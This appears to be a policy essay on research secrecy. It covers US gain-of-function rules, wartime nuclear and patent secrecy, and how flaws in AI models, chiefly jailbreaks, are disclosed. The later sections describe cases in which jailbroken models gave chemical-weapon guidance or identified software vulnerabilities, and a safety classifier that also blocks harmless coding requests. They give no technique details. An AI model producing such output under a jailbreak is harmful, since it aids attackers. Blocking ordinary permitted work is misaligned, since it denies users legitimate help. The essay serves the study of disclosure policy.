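Three accidents in government laboratories in 2014 shifted attention to the risk of pathogens escaping. CDC staff may have been exposed to live anthrax, forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s turned up in a storeroom, and the CDC shipped samples of a mild bird flu contaminated with H5N1. None of the accidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but they weakened the argument that the best laboratories could be trusted to contain their pathogens. In July a group founded by the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called for a halt to work that might create pandemic pathogens until the risks had been measured. That October the government paused funding for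 gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause affected 18 projects, seven of which soon received exceptions.

In 2017 a review framework replaced the pause. Funding agencies were to send proposals for research that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen to a panel in the health department, which would weigh the risks and benefits before any money was paid. By the end of 2022 the panel had reviewed only three projects. Few scientists may have wanted to do such work, or the definition may have missed much of it. The biosecurity board leaned toward the second explanation. It proposed extending review beyond pathogens with a high death rate, because Covid-19 had shown that a less deadly virus could still devastate the world (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022).

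A policy that followed in May 2024 required special review for more studies than before, though it was narrower than a proposal from the previous year, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the risky experiments. Review before an experiment can also involve secrecy, since outsiders may not find out what officials approved or why.

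The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an order that cut off federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reports that he implied such work could have caused the Covid-19 pandemic. Scientists and governments still disagree about whether it did. The order gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, but they took more than 14 months.

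| Measure | What officials judged | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on H5N1, 2011–12 | Finished papers | 2 papers |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Certain work on influenza, SARS and MERS | 18 projects, 7 of them exempted |
| Review framework, 2017 | Proposals that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen | 3 projects by the end of 2022 |
| Broader policy, 2024 | Proposals involving a wider range of pathogens | The 2025 order overtook it |
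| Executive order, 2025 | Existing grants that might fit a broad definition | More than 40 suspended, 172 more flagged |
| Policy of July 2026 | Work on any pathogen | Too early to tell |

### The ban of 2026

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), its director called this the first explicit prohibition. The ban covers seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment, or bringing back an extinct one. It applies if the work could also have serious consequences for society, which can include an information hazard. The policy applies to any pathogen, whereas earlier rules relied on lists of organisms.

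If a project might produce one of these outcomes, the researcher and the university must assess its risks and benefits and plan how to avoid the outcome. A single independent body then reviews the project, normally within 90 days, and advises the agency that would fund it. Until now, funding agencies have had a large part in reviewing work they wanted to support. If an approved experiment unexpectedly meets the definition, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

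The provisions on publication are much weaker. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks, and journals "could consider" a stricter review of sensitive papers. Researchers may have to warn a publisher in advance if this is part of their safety plan. The policy prohibits purely computational work only if it involves a country or organisation on the government's list of concern. A group of officials will monitor research that combines biology with AI.

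Funding agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The suspensions under the 2025 order last until the agencies have issued their guidance and the new review system exists.

### What restraint has cost

There is no public data on how many accidents or attacks these measures have prevented, though the interruptions to research are easier to count. Prevented leaks go unrecorded, and serious leaks are so rare that a few years without one are weak evidence that the measures work.

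In June 2025, NIH's *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025) set out how the agency would carry out the president's order. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, found that at least 22 of the more than 40 suspended grants concerned tuberculosis. NIH's deputy director had sent the White House a list of 172 more grants that the agency might suspend. Tuberculosis is dangerous, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, so most people who worried about engineered pandemics did not have it in mind. The order may have affected so many tuberculosis grants because it covers work that could make a pathogen resistant to treatment, and scientists have to study resistance to develop better tuberculosis drugs.

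According to a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at NIH's infectious-disease institute listed the projects that might fit the definition, then removed those they judged did not. NIH's leaders said the staff should not have made that judgment and ordered a pause for every project on the original list. The pause therefore included work that the agency's own experts had considered safe enough to leave out. An overly broad pause may be justified if the review is quick, but this one lasted more than a year.

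ASM, the American microbiologists' society, protested that the suspended research was already closely reviewed and that stopping it would slow the development of treatments and diagnostic tests. Virologists had argued similarly in 2014, when a group called Scientists for Science said that laboratories could study dangerous pathogens safely and that medicine depended on this research. Paul Duprex, a virologist who helped found the group, regarded that year's accidents as exceptions to a good record and wanted better laboratory safety instead of a halt. Ian Lipkin, a virologist at Columbia University, signed both the group's statement and the one calling for a halt.

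This reply is stronger for accidents than for misuse. Better buildings and training can make an escape less likely, and in August 2026 NIH proposed new biosafety rules that would cover all hazardous organisms while cutting paperwork for low-risk work. But even the best-run laboratory cannot control what readers do with its published results. A good safety record is also little evidence about the risk of an accident that might happen once in a century and kill millions.

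People on both sides worried about the wording of the 2026 policy. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of ASM, who would have preferred the government to invest in safer facilities and training. Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, told a reporter that the policy could turn out too permissive or too restrictive (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). Gigi Gronvall, one of Lewis's co-authors, thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general.

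The policy leaves much to officials' interpretation. It bans dangerous gain-of-function research on the grounds that the risks outweigh the benefits, but under a footnote, officials should weigh the benefits when the work could contribute to vaccines or drugs. Researchers can also lose funding if they fail to recognise an unexpected result as forbidden. Given that penalty and a vague definition, cautious scientists may choose another subject even if their work would have been allowed.

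Some of the forbidden research may also continue elsewhere. The ban applies to federal money, and the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all such work by American organisations. It asks laboratories without federal funding to follow equivalent rules but cannot oblige them. Scientists in other countries also have the necessary skills. In 2013 a Chinese team published experiments, done before the voluntary halt, on whether H5N1 could gain the ability to spread among mammals. NIH is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, so an American ban could still greatly reduce the amount of dangerous work. American officials will find it difficult to see how much of that work moves to private or foreign laboratories, and whether those laboratories are less safe.

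The new review body must publish its recommendations every year, with sensitive details removed. Those reports will show how many proposals it turned down, but will not include the experiments, dangerous or useful, that scientists decided not to propose.

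## How much does secrecy slow research, and whom does it slow?

Secrecy about finished work is easier to study than experiments that scientists never propose, which leave no record. Finished work usually becomes public eventually, and historians and economists can then see who had to do without it. The strongest example in favor of secrecy dates from 1940, when American physicists withheld a measurement on carbon while German researchers were ruling out graphite, a form of carbon, for use in reactors.

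### A pact among physicists

In early 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more neutrons, they could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, tried to get other physicists to keep this research secret. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), he wanted laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark to exchange manuscripts privately. Authors would still send papers to journals, to prove who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard first raised the idea, though he later agreed to abide by a majority vote.

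Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join the secrecy pact. They doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual pact, and feared losing credit and funding to anyone who broke it. A mistaken press release also led them to think that Americans had already published the main discovery. In April 1939 they reported that splitting a uranium nucleus released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The report prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and official research programmes followed. This is good evidence that publication sped up a dangerous rival's research, although the French team had already revealed in March that splitting uranium releases some neutrons, and others could have counted them.

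Szilard had more success a year later. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many. Graphite was convenient, and the main alternative, heavy water, was extremely scarce. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that the carbon in graphite absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep the result secret. The following January, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured a much higher absorption. Germany chose heavy water and never got enough of it. Weart says only that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

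The secrecy slowed allies as well as enemies. Weart adds that British scientists, and French scientists who had escaped to Britain, also neglected carbon, and that Fermi's result could have turned their attention to it.

By the summer of 1940, a committee of American physicists was reviewing papers on fission before publication and holding back the sensitive ones, without government involvement. Louis Turner of Princeton had already agreed to withhold a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new element, later called plutonium, that would itself split. But in June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of that process because they had not seen its connection with fission. Like Hellman in the 1970s, they could not avoid revealing a secret because nobody had told them what it was.

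### Could Germany have used the measurement?

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) disputes the usual story about graphite. Physicists use millibarns to measure how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons. Fermi's figure for carbon was 3.0, close to the modern 3.15, but Park and colleagues think he got that close by luck, because his method had errors. When American researchers repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9. Bothe's figure was 7.5, give or take 1, and a German colleague had calculated that a chain reaction was impossible above 7.8.

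Bothe's figure was high partly because his graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. It had impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, compared with 1.4 to 3.4 in the American graphites. Bothe had burned some graphite and tested the ash for impurities, not knowing that boron escapes during burning. Fermi had done the same experiment two weeks earlier, and the missing boron puzzled his colleagues too.

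The Germans soon found the boron themselves, and Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist in Göttingen, reported it in April 1941. A German army review in February 1942 acknowledged the impurity but concluded that nobody could make purer carbon in practice. Imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, had stopped in January 1940, and German steelmakers were short of all kinds of coke. The Americans found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania. Park and colleagues therefore regard the German choice as a reasonable response to shortages.

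If they are right, the Germans would have learned from Fermi's number that carbon was suitable, but not where to get any that was pure enough. An earlier hint might still have helped a little, since a Siemens manager claimed after the war that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940. German secrecy may also have hurt the project. The army circulated reports only to those it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly.

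### What the silence gave away

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, noticed that foreign journals had stopped mentioning fission. He concluded that scientists abroad were working on it in secret, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort (Pais 1990, *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*). This is a clear example of Bostrom's warning that trying to hide something can reveal its value.

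Historians accept that Flerov made this inference but doubt that it decided Soviet policy. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb, thought the letter may have played some role. The physicist Rudolf Peierls wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1995 that it was unclear whether the letter would have mattered by itself. Spies had already supplied better information. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says that a British report on how to build an atomic bomb reached Moscow in October 1941. Nobody acted on it at first, because the German army was approaching the city and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942 and a crash programme only after Hiroshima. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, also say that intelligence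 reports aroused the Kremlin's interest.

Open publication had helped too. Holloway describes how two Soviet physicists calculated that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of uranium, using a paper that Peierls had wondered whether to publish.

The hydrogen bomb gives a rough idea of how long secrecy can delay a determined rival. American physicists found the key idea for a practical design in spring 1951, and Soviet physicists reached it independently in early 1954, according to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996). That lead of about three years matches the gap between Cocks's secret version of RSA and Diffie and Hellman's paper. Espionage did not shorten the American lead much. The spy Klaus Fuchs had passed on early American designs, but they did not work, and Soviet physicists spent years trying to make one of them practical.

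### Eleven thousand secret patents

We can't know how the war would have gone if Fermi had published his number. But the United States also imposed secrecy on thousands of inventions and lifted most of it on a single day, which gives economists something close to an experiment.

From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an application secret. Inventors who disobeyed risked a fine, prison and loss of the patent. The office issued more than 11,000 such orders, covering about one application in 25, for inventions from radar to synthetic rubber. An order took effect when any one of four agencies recommended it, but all four had to agree to lift it, so the most cautious agency decided whether an application stayed secret. Most of the orders ended on 30 November 1945.

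Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that date to estimate what secrecy did to later invention. The secret patents were more important than average, so simply comparing them with open patents would mix the effect of secrecy with the quality of the inventions. Gross instead compared long periods of secrecy with short ones. An application from 1940 might stay secret for five years, while one from 1945 stayed secret for months. Let S be the share of secret patents that later patents cited, and O the same share for open patents in the same technical class and filing year. The effect of shorter secrecy is then

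(S₁₉₄₅ − O₁₉₄₅) − (S₁₉₄₀ − O₁₉₄₀).

If officials applied the same standard throughout the war, the difference in quality cancels out. To check this, Gross looked for the same pattern in applications that officials had reviewed but left open, and in firms' citations to their own patents. Neither showed it. The second result was to be expected, because a firm always knew about its own inventions.

Among firms outside the government's wartime research programme, a secret patent filed in 1945 was nearly 15% more likely to attract a later citation than one filed in 1940, after this adjustment. The gap appeared in inventions from three to four years after the original application, then faded. Inventors eventually caught up, but some of the work that would have come in between never appeared. Gross detected no effect for firms inside the programme, which had a government customer and could ask permission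 to share a secret invention with suppliers.

Secrecy also changed what firms worked on. Gross compared each firm's patenting before and after the war with the share of its wartime applications that officials had made secret. The estimates imply that a small firm with half its applications in a field under secrecy was about 34 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s than a similar firm with almost none. The estimate for large firms was about 11 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Some small firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross thinks this is unlikely to explain the result, because large firms are usually the ones that can switch to trade secrets.

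To study commercial use, Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new technical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. The evidence covers only one company, and customers may have been able to buy substitutes elsewhere.

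The orders kept the inventions out of public view. Until 1945, new words from the titles of secret patents were no more common in other patents or in books than words from open ones. In 1945, use of the words from secret patents jumped. That test cannot detect spying, because spies do not publish what they steal. Gross also left out the atomic bomb patents, most of which stayed secret after 1945. The total effect on American invention remains unknown, because the fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly both before and after the war.

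### Genes and mice

Two studies in biology concern restrictions that the company Celera imposed for profit. Between 1999 and 2001, Celera raced the public Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA. It let anyone look at its results but required a deal to redistribute them or use them commercially. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, and by 2003 the project had sequenced all the restricted genes.

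Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, followed 1,682 genes whose use Celera had restricted. By 2009 they had an average of 1.2 publications on their links to disease and other traits, against 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of them were used in a diagnostic test, against 5.4% of the others. But Celera's genes might have been less promising, so Williams made two more comparisons. One followed the same genes before and after their restrictions ended, which removes any fixed differences between genes. The other compared Celera genes that became free early with those that became free late. A gene became free when the public project sequenced it, and signs of its scientific value did not predict when that would happen, so the timing was close to accidental. Williams concluded that the restrictions had reduced later research and product development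 by about 20% to 30%.

Williams also describes a 2008 study by Murray and co-authors on genetically engineered mice, whose use in research DuPont had restricted. The study compared citations to papers on these mice with citations to matched papers on other mice, before and after access opened. Citations to papers on the affected mice rose by 20% to 40% relative to the others. General growth in mouse research would have raised citations to both groups, so the difference points to access as the cause. The restrictions had also made research less varied.

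None of this proves that the companies slowed science overall. Celera may have started sequencing because it expected to profit, and its competition may have led the public project to finish sooner. Williams's estimate takes the sequencing as given and measures only the effect of the restrictions afterwards.

### What carries over to AI safety

The percentages do not apply to secret AI research. Celera's genes were visible to everyone, so the gene study measures the effect of restrictions on use, which are milder than full secrecy. Withholding an AI finding could slow outsiders more, because they may not know the finding exists, but no law stops them from rediscovering and publishing it. The studies also count citations, papers and products without assessing whether each one did good. In dual-use research, some of the lost follow-on work would have been harmful, and secrecy is meant to prevent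 that work.

The unequal burden is more likely to carry over to AI. Secrecy orders did the most measurable harm to small firms and to those outside the government's programme. In AI, the comparable groups are university and independent safety researchers. Independent researchers have argued that developers' secrecy leaves them too poorly informed to do useful work, and that they may repeat or misdirect research as a result. This is their own testimony, and they cannot see what is being withheld from them. No published study seems to have measured how much AI safety work has been duplicated, misdirected or delayed because of secrecy.

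A developer could make such a study possible by releasing a batch of old safety findings on the same day, some withheld for two years and others for two months. Researchers could then compare the work that followed each group with the work that followed similar findings published without delay, much as Gross did. The developer could also help by identifying outside projects that had repeated something it already knew.

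Secrecy could slow outside safety researchers more than rival developers. Suppose a developer withholds a training method that makes models both safer and more capable. In Commey's model, a group that finds an equivalent at a constant rate of λ per year waits 1/λ years on average. A rival developer has many engineers, similar models to experiment on and recruits who know roughly what works elsewhere, so its rate might be 1.5 a year, for an average wait of eight months. An outside safety researcher has few of these resources and might have a rate of 0.2 a year, for an average wait of five years.

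Secrecy would then keep the capability from a rival for eight months, but the world would lose five years of outside safety work on the method. That could still be worthwhile if the rival is reckless, or if outsiders could have done little with the method. It would not be worthwhile if outsiders would have found a serious flaw in the method before several developers adopted it. The lead would be longer, and the case for secrecy stronger, for a finding that rivals could hardly reach by themselves, such as one that depends on an unusual experiment.

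### When AI agents do the research

AI agents such as OpenAI's Astra models already do original research. If an agent can repeat a year's work in a few weeks, duplication wastes less, and a secret gives its owner a shorter lead. Both the costs and the benefits of secrecy would shrink, but not necessarily in proportion. The first row below uses the same invented rates as before, and the other two suppose that agents multiply them:

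| | Rival developer's average wait | Outside safety researcher's average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Without agents | 8 months | 5 years |
| Agents make both five times as fast | 1.6 months | 1 year |
| Agents make the rival five times as fast and the outsider twice as fast | 1.6 months | 2.5 years |

The last row may be the most realistic, because running many agents takes a lot of computing power, and developers have more of it than universities do. In that case, agents would nearly eliminate the delay for rivals and halve it for outsiders.

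The value of a shorter lead depends on the purpose of secrecy. If all research moves five times as fast, a developer can make as much progress in 1.6 months as it once did in eight, so the shorter lead keeps it just as far ahead of its rivals. But hospitals, regulators and vaccine makers will not all speed up as much as the laboratories. If secrecy is meant to give them time to prepare, 1.6 months is much less useful than eight.

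Agents are also better at repeating work than at correcting its direction. An outsider with an open-weight model and enough computing power could use them to rediscover a general method for finding deception inside a model. But adding more agents would not reveal how a developer's unreleased model behaved in a private test, or that the developer had tried the safeguard the outsider prefers and seen it fail. Without that information, the outsider may use the agents to keep improving that safeguard.

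## Do disclosure rules for software work for flaws in AI models?

Outside researchers often find flaws in released models that the developer missed. They then have to decide whom to tell and how long to wait before telling everyone else, as Project Zero does with software flaws. Much of the debate concerns jailbreaks, which get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests.

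Coordinated disclosure suits software because the vendor can usually fix the flaw before the finder publishes the details. With a trained model, it is often unclear whether anyone has fixed the flaw or who would need to fix it.

### Incomplete repairs

A programmer fixes a bug by changing the lines of code that caused it. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted together during training, so there are no faulty lines to change. The developer can train the model further or filter its inputs and outputs, but the underlying weakness may remain.

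Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes such a repair. Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic thinks making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

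Blocking 99% of attempts may not be enough if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. That figure overstates the danger from the Fable 5 flaw, because Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. A company can also ban a customer who keeps triggering its filter. But publishing a more harmful jailbreak after a fix that blocks 99% of attempts would still help patient attackers.

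The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. A software patch usually causes users little trouble, but publicity about a jailbreak can lead a developer to block too much, including requests from programmers trying to make their code safer.

Further training can undo a fix to a model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that people can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it (train it further on new data). Standard tests often miss the change. A developer that retrains its own model runs a similar risk, so a jailbreak that had been fixed when a researcher published it might work again on a later version. But publication also lets outsiders check each new version for the old flaw. If only the developer knows the technique, users depend on the developer to keep checking.

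Unlike most software vendors, companies that run models on their own servers can update every user's copy at once. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker impersonate a user. CAISI's attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. Project Zero's 90 days for repair and 30 for installation would be far too long for such a flaw. Other flaws may have no good repair after a year, so a single deadline for all AI flaws makes little sense.

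### One flaw, many developers

Stanford HAI, a research institute, explains that flaws in one model often appear in others trained on similar data or built in a similar way. A researcher who reports a flaw to one developer, waits for a fix and then publishes may therefore expose the users of every other affected model.

Waiting for every developer to fix a flaw is difficult too. If five AI developers each independently met deadlines 95.5% of the time, as Project Zero's vendors do, there would be about a one-in-five chance that at least one was late. Each extra recipient also increases the risk of a leak. But Project Zero's policy of telling only the vendor works less well for AI, because one developer's filter doesn't protect another developer's model.

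Developers do not seem to solve this problem by telling one another. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. In its disclosure policy on HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for companies, Anthropic asks finders to report separately to each affected organisation. Filling in the forms to tell a dozen organisations could take a day or more, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*.

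### Copies nobody can recall

Once a developer has released an open-weight model, nobody can recall the copies. The developer can publish a corrected version, but attackers can keep the old one. In the invented example of a software flaw, withholding the details did less harm than publishing them when no repair was possible. This seems to favour secrecy about flaws in open-weight models.

But that example assumed that most attackers needed the finding. Özcan and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. Publishing a jailbreak for an open-weight model therefore gives many attackers little they could not already get. Publication is more dangerous if the same technique works on the more capable models that companies keep on their own servers. The best time to find a flaw in an open-weight model is before its release, when the developer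 can still repair it or decide not to release the model.

Open-weight models also limit how long a repair to any other model is useful. In May 2026, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, reported CAISI's finding that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading closed models at cyber tasks. If that gap persists, a perfect repair to a leading closed model would keep a given hacking ability from attackers for about eight months, after which they could download an open-weight model with the same ability and remove its safeguards.

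### What happened to the reports

The Fable 5 case shows what can go wrong when nobody has agreed on how to handle a report. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. After learning of the Amazon report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic said at the time that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described this as the start of a fragile truce.

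Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a vulnerability, and every model that Anthropic tested could do the same. The company had an interest in calling the flaw minor, but CAISI's testers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong, both before and after the repair. If Anthropic was right, losing access to the model for two and a half weeks was out of proportion to the flaw.

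Afterwards Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily attackers can learn of it. A technique that is already public gets the maximum score for ease of discovery, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity rating. But if the jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond what they already have, the overall rating is zero, however widely known it is. On this scale, secrecy is worthwhile only while the model can do something dangerous that other available tools cannot.

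Private testing by invited government researchers has gone more smoothly. Burges Salmon reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which led OpenAI to change its products, policy enforcement and classifier training. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the institute credits the deep access that OpenAI and Anthropic gave it, including non-public details of safeguards.

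Researchers who report flaws uninvited have had less success. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to xAI, now SpaceXAI, in October 2025. The report included redacted evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. By August 2026, Barton-Cooper had received only an automated reply. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) reports that an earlier team told several companies about a weakness in their commercial language models, and that most of the companies did not fix it at the time.

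Responses in these cases range from a fix in one day to no answer in ten months, but the cases don't show what delay is typical. Project Zero publishes software vendors' response records, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that neither governments nor the public can see how quickly AI developers respond to jailbreaks.

### A standard report and somewhere to send it

The fullest proposal for fixing this is *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Two of its 34 authors, Longpre and Appel, summarised it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025). The proposal covers harmful and untrustworthy behaviour as well as security problems, because many existing bounty programs pay only for reports of security problems.

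The first part of the proposal is a standard report. The finder would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, the finder would also measure how often the bad output appears. This would help with a common reason companies reject reports. Piao and colleagues found five companies that excluded AI flaws because they could not reproduce them reliably.

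The paper also proposes that developers offer a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. Terms of service often forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, so a researcher may have to break them to find a flaw. But one company's promise does not bind other companies whose models have the same flaw, and it cannot override criminal law. For example, some image models can produce child sexual abuse material, and even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

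Finally, the paper proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass each report to everyone who could help repair the flaw, including rival developers, companies that build products on the model, and sites that host copies of it. The center would set a delay before publication and consider requests to extend it. This would spare finders the work of contacting each company and prevent any single developer from suppressing a report. However, the center would also hold a collection of unrepaired flaws that attackers would want to steal.

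Longpre and colleagues tried to reduce that danger with FLARE-AI, a reporting tool they released in July 2026. A finder answers as few as six questions, and the tool produces a machine-readable report and suggests who should receive it. It does not store reports centrally, and the finder chooses where to send them. At launch it was still a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. The tool makes it easier to report a flaw to many developers, but it cannot make them reply, and it cannot decide when a finder may publish.

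### What developers had adopted by late 2026

Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies in 2025. Thirty-six percent had no public way to report a vulnerability, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks, three accepted reports of them. One of Google's reasons for excluding them was that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That test is sensible for ordinary security, where the danger is that one customer will get at another's data, but it doesn't work for a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon, because the victims may never have used the product.

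The largest developers had different rules in the summer of 2026:

| Program | Jailbreaks it accepts | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal ones, for selected models | Selected applicants only; everything confidential |
| OpenAI's public safety bounty | None; it covers other kinds of flaw | Open to applicants |
| Anthropic's bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Those that draw out weapons information | Accepted applicants only; no disclosure without consent, even after a repair |
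| Anthropic's cyber program | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone; no payment or confidentiality agreement |
| Disclosure programs at Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI | None | Google relies on feedback buttons in its products; SpaceXAI gives an email address |

OpenAI doubled the top reward in its biology program from $25,000 to $50,000 in 2026. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI said it handles jailbreaks in occasional private campaigns rather than through its public safety bounty, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*.

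These confidentiality agreements prevent attackers from using a jailbreak before the developer fixes it, but unlike the delay in coordinated disclosure, they never expire. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that it is unclear whether a participant may tell a second developer whose model has the same flaw. An agreement can leave the second model exposed in order to protect the first developer's reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that agreements keep the prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers warn governments and other affected developers. Researchers could also describe their work in general terms after the flaw is fixed or after a reasonable delay.

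Anthropic's cyber program already comes close to this. Researchers may publish once they and the company agree on the timing, and they may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic says it has also run a bounty on safeguards it had not yet deployed, which let researchers find flaws before attackers could exploit them.

Legal protection for researchers has spread unevenly. In Piao and colleagues' study, two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI flaws had some form of safe harbor, compared with 18% of the others. In January 2026 HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that companies adopting it promise not to sue researchers, to waive some of their terms of service and to support researchers if third parties sue them. This safe harbor covers only systems the company owns or controls. In July, agencies from the United States,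 Britain, Japan and the Netherlands issued joint guidance on running disclosure programs for software, with suggested safe-harbor wording, according to another issue of *Policy Pulse*.

Developers also have a legal reason to avoid reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a risk could later help victims prove negligence. A company that never acknowledges a jailbreak may more easily claim it did not know about it. A coordination center would weaken that excuse by keeping proof that it delivered the report.

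### Does publication lead to better safeguards?

Nobody seems to have estimated how publication affects AI safeguards, as Arora and colleagues did for software patches, so the evidence is indirect.

Safeguards have improved while researchers have been publishing attacks on them. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that AISI found this improvement in December 2025 but could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested. Developers were also learning from private reports and their own tests over the same period, so publication may have contributed little to the improvement. OpenAI's repairs after the British and American tests show that developers can act on a flaw without publicity.

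A better test is whether published techniques still work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that, in research by one of them, combining simple, publicly available techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of four frontier models. The developers of those two models had not used the published work to block even these simple methods, which attackers could read about too. The other two models did better. Their developers may have learned from the published work, or they may have built stronger safeguards for other reasons.

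Public pressure seems to change how companies accept reports. Anthropic opened its cyber program after the government's action against Fable 5, but kept its program on weapons of mass destruction closed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the weapons risk is no smaller. They test safeguards and would benefit from more open programs, but the timing supports their explanation. Still, a government order that takes a product off the market puts much more pressure on a company than a research paper does.

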